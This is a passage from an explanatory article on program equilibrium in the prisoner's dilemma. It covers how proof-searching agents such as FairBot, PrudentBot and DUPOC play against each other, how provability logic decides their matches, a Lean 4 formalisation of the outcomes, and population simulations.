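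For large k, DUPOC's proof search against CooperateBot succeeds, so DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot, and TitForTatBot therefore cooperates with DUPOC. S can prove that this search succeeds for all large k at once. DUPOC therefore finds a proof that TitForTatBot cooperates, so it cooperates too, and both get 2.

OBot defects against DUPOC because DUPOC defects against DefectBot. Since "OBot cooperates" is false, DUPOC finds no proof of it and defects too, so both get 0. A proof in S that OBot defects may be very long, but that doesn't affect DUPOC, which searches only for a proof that OBot cooperates.

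EBot cooperates with DUPOC for large k, but only because DUPOC's search fails against DefectBot. To prove that EBot cooperates, DUPOC would need a certificate that its own search against DefectBot fails, so the outcome is open, as it is for DBot. A failed search leaves a match open only if the failure makes φ true, because soundness determines the outcome when the failure makes φ false.

### Agents without a budget

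Barasz and colleagues have a mechanical method that decides every match between what they call modal agents. These agents have no budget. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent's actions are provable, so it can be written as a formula of provability logic. Let B be "the opponent cooperates with me" and E be "the opponent defects against DefectBot". The agents then cooperate under these conditions:

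- CooperateBot: always, which is ¬⊥.
- DefectBot: never, which is ⊥.
- FairBot: □B.
- PrudentBot: □B and □(¬□⊥ → E).

PrudentBot's second condition says in PA that PA+1 proves E, because PA+1 proves exactly what PA can derive from its own consistency.

When two modal agents meet, each agent's formula refers to the other's action, but only inside a box. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such a pair of formulas has a solution, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. The actions therefore depend only on the formulas, not on how the programmers wrote the code.

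The solution comes from evaluating the formulas at a series of worlds w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on. □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every earlier world. The calculation has three steps:

1. At w₀, treat every box as true, since there are no earlier worlds, and work out both actions.
2. At each later world, keep a box □φ true only if □φ and φ were both true at the world before. Then work out the actions again.
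3. Stop when no box changes from one world to the next. The actions at that point are the answer.

□⊥ is true at w₀, so w₀ represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and every proof search succeeds. At w₁ PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, at w₂ PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 isn't, and so on. All these theories are consistent for the ordinary natural numbers, so the agent's actual action is the one the calculation gives at every world from some point on.

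| World | FairBot against its copy | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | C | C | C |
| w₁ | C | D | C |
| w₂ | C | D | D |
| w₃ | C | D | D |

When FairBot meets its copy, both cooperate at w₀ because both searches succeed there. At w₁ each boxed statement is still true because the other agent cooperated at w₀, and this repeats at every later world. Mutual defection would also be consistent with the code, but the calculation never reaches it because both searches succeed at the start.

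Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula is □⊥. This is true at w₀, but ⊥ is false there, so □⊥ is false from w₁ onwards and FairBot defects. PrudentBot's formula against CooperateBot settles on defection one world later, because its DefectBot check assumes that PA is consistent, and that assumption is first true at w₁.

If an agent's action settles at wₙ, meaning it is the same from that world onwards, then PA+n proves that the agent takes it. For example, PA proves that two FairBots cooperate, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. These theories are sound, so the agent does take the settled action.

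The calculation always ends. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that a box can change only once, from true to false. Ten boxes can therefore change at most ten times in total. The boxes at one world also determine the boxes at the next, so if no box changes from one world to the next, none will change at any later world.

To work out what an agent will finally do, it isn't enough to check that the actions have stopped changing. Barasz and colleagues define an agent called WaitFairBot_K, which defects at every world up to w_K whatever its opponent does. With K = 1,000, it defects against CooperateBot for 1,001 worlds and then cooperates forever. Someone who stopped after a hundred identical actions would wrongly conclude that it defects forever. Checking the boxed formulas as well would prevent this mistake, because the truth value of at least one of them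 changes at each of those 1,001 worlds.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues wrote a Haskell program to calculate such actions, which they describe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Using a program is safer than working by hand. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Modal combat* pairs FairBot with an agent that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent cooperates. The entry gives the result as false, meaning that this agent defects. But the agent defects only at w₀ and w₁ and cooperates from w₂ onwards, so it cooperates. The same answer follows from soundness. If the agent defected, it would have proved that FairBot cooperates, so FairBot would in fact cooperate. FairBot would then have proved that the agent cooperates, so the agent would cooperate, which is a contradiction.

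The method also settles the match between FairBot and DBot, whose outcome is an open question for agents with a budget. DBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot defects against DefectBot. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove in PA that it defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove that an unlimited search fails. In the calculation, FairBot cooperates at w₀ and defects from w₁ onwards, so it gets 3 and DBot gets −1.

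Provability logic can decide all these matches partly because it can express so little. It can't express "every agent", so it can't describe an agent that cooperates with every opponent that is safe from exploitation. It also can't describe Tennenholtz's program, which compares source code.

A predictable agent can be beaten in games where each action loses to some other action. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes an agent that, at each world, plays whatever beats its opponent's action at the previous world. A modal opponent eventually settles on one action, and from then on this agent beats it. For any finite set of modal agents, a modal version of this agent beats all of them.

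### Checking the outcomes by machine

Duclaux and colleagues use the proof assistant Lean 4, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Their 159,000 lines of code contain about 11,000 theorems and lemmas and took about two months to write. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on the language models Claude Opus and Claude Fable wrote most of the code. That doesn't make the proofs less reliable, because the kernel applies the same checks whoever wrote them. The code adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones and never uses "sorry", the keyword that lets an author leave a proof unfinished.

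The kernel guarantees that each theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe the agents the researchers intended. Suppose the definition of running a program mistakenly gave each program its own code instead of its opponent's. DUPOC would then search for a proof that DUPOC cooperates, whoever the opponent was. For large k it would find one, and the kernel would accept a theorem that DUPOC cooperates with DefectBot.

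Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that a reader has to check, including the axioms of S, the length of a proof, the sentence □_k φ, the coding of programs as numbers, the way a sentence names a program, and the evaluator that determines what a program plays. The evaluator specifies that a proof search succeeds if a short enough proof exists, but it doesn't run the search. The theorems establish whether such a proof exists.

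A reader also has to trust the formal logic library the code builds on, and to read each theorem's statement carefully. The theorem about DUPOC and CUPOD covers every budget, but the one about two DUPOC agents covers only sufficiently large budgets and gives no threshold. A reader therefore cannot use the second theorem to work out what two DUPOC agents do with a budget of a million.

The Lean theorems decide all but nine of the 78 pairings. Four of those nine involve DUPOC, and the other five involve CIMCIC. If DUPOC or CIMCIC finds its proof, both players cooperate. Otherwise it defects and gets 3, unless the opponent can prove this defection and defects too.

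A separate Lean library by A. M. Berns (2026) covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues. Those agents have no budget, so the library doesn't deal with proof lengths.

### How much the open pairings matter

The table gives the outcomes for the main set of eight programs when all budgets are equal and large. Each entry is the action that the program on the left takes against the program at the top. "Coop", "Defect" and "TFT" stand for CooperateBot, DefectBot and TitForTatBot.

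| | Coop | Defect | TFT | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coop** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **Defect** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **TFT** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| **DBot** | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **OBot** | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **EBot** | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **DUPOC** | C | D | C | D or C | D | D or C | C | D |
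| **CUPOD** | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

Only DUPOC's actions against DBot and EBot are open. It cooperates with both if the certificates fit within its budget and defects against both otherwise.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations that start with random shares of the eight programs. Every population reaches full cooperation if the certificates don't fit, and 95.9% do if they fit. When the certificates don't fit, most populations end as a mixture of CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot. These three all cooperate with each other, and the pairings among them are all decided.

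The 4.1% left at full defection may only have needed more time. In a population made up almost entirely of DefectBot and OBot, DUPOC gets 0 from both and 2 from its own copies. If DUPOC's share is s, its average payoff is 2s, so it takes a time of roughly 1/(2s) to spread. The simulations stopped at time one billion, which is too early if DUPOC's share has fallen below about one in two billion.

The choice of programs has an effect of similar size. Duclaux and colleagues kept the assumption that certificates don't fit and added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DUPOC. The share of populations with full cooperation then fell from 100% to 97.5%. It returned to 100% when they also added CIMCIC and its mirror image.

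The open question affects which cooperative mixtures are stable. In a population of two-thirds CooperateBot and one-third DUPOC, everyone gets 2. A new DBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot. If the certificates don't fit, it gets −1 from each DUPOC, averages about 1.67, and dies out. If they fit, it gets 2 from each DUPOC, averages about 2.67, and spreads. By Duclaux and colleagues' own payoffs, then, this mixture is an equilibrium only if the certificates don't fit, although they say that the set of fully cooperative equilibria is the same under both assumptions. A population of DUPOC alone is an equilibrium either way.
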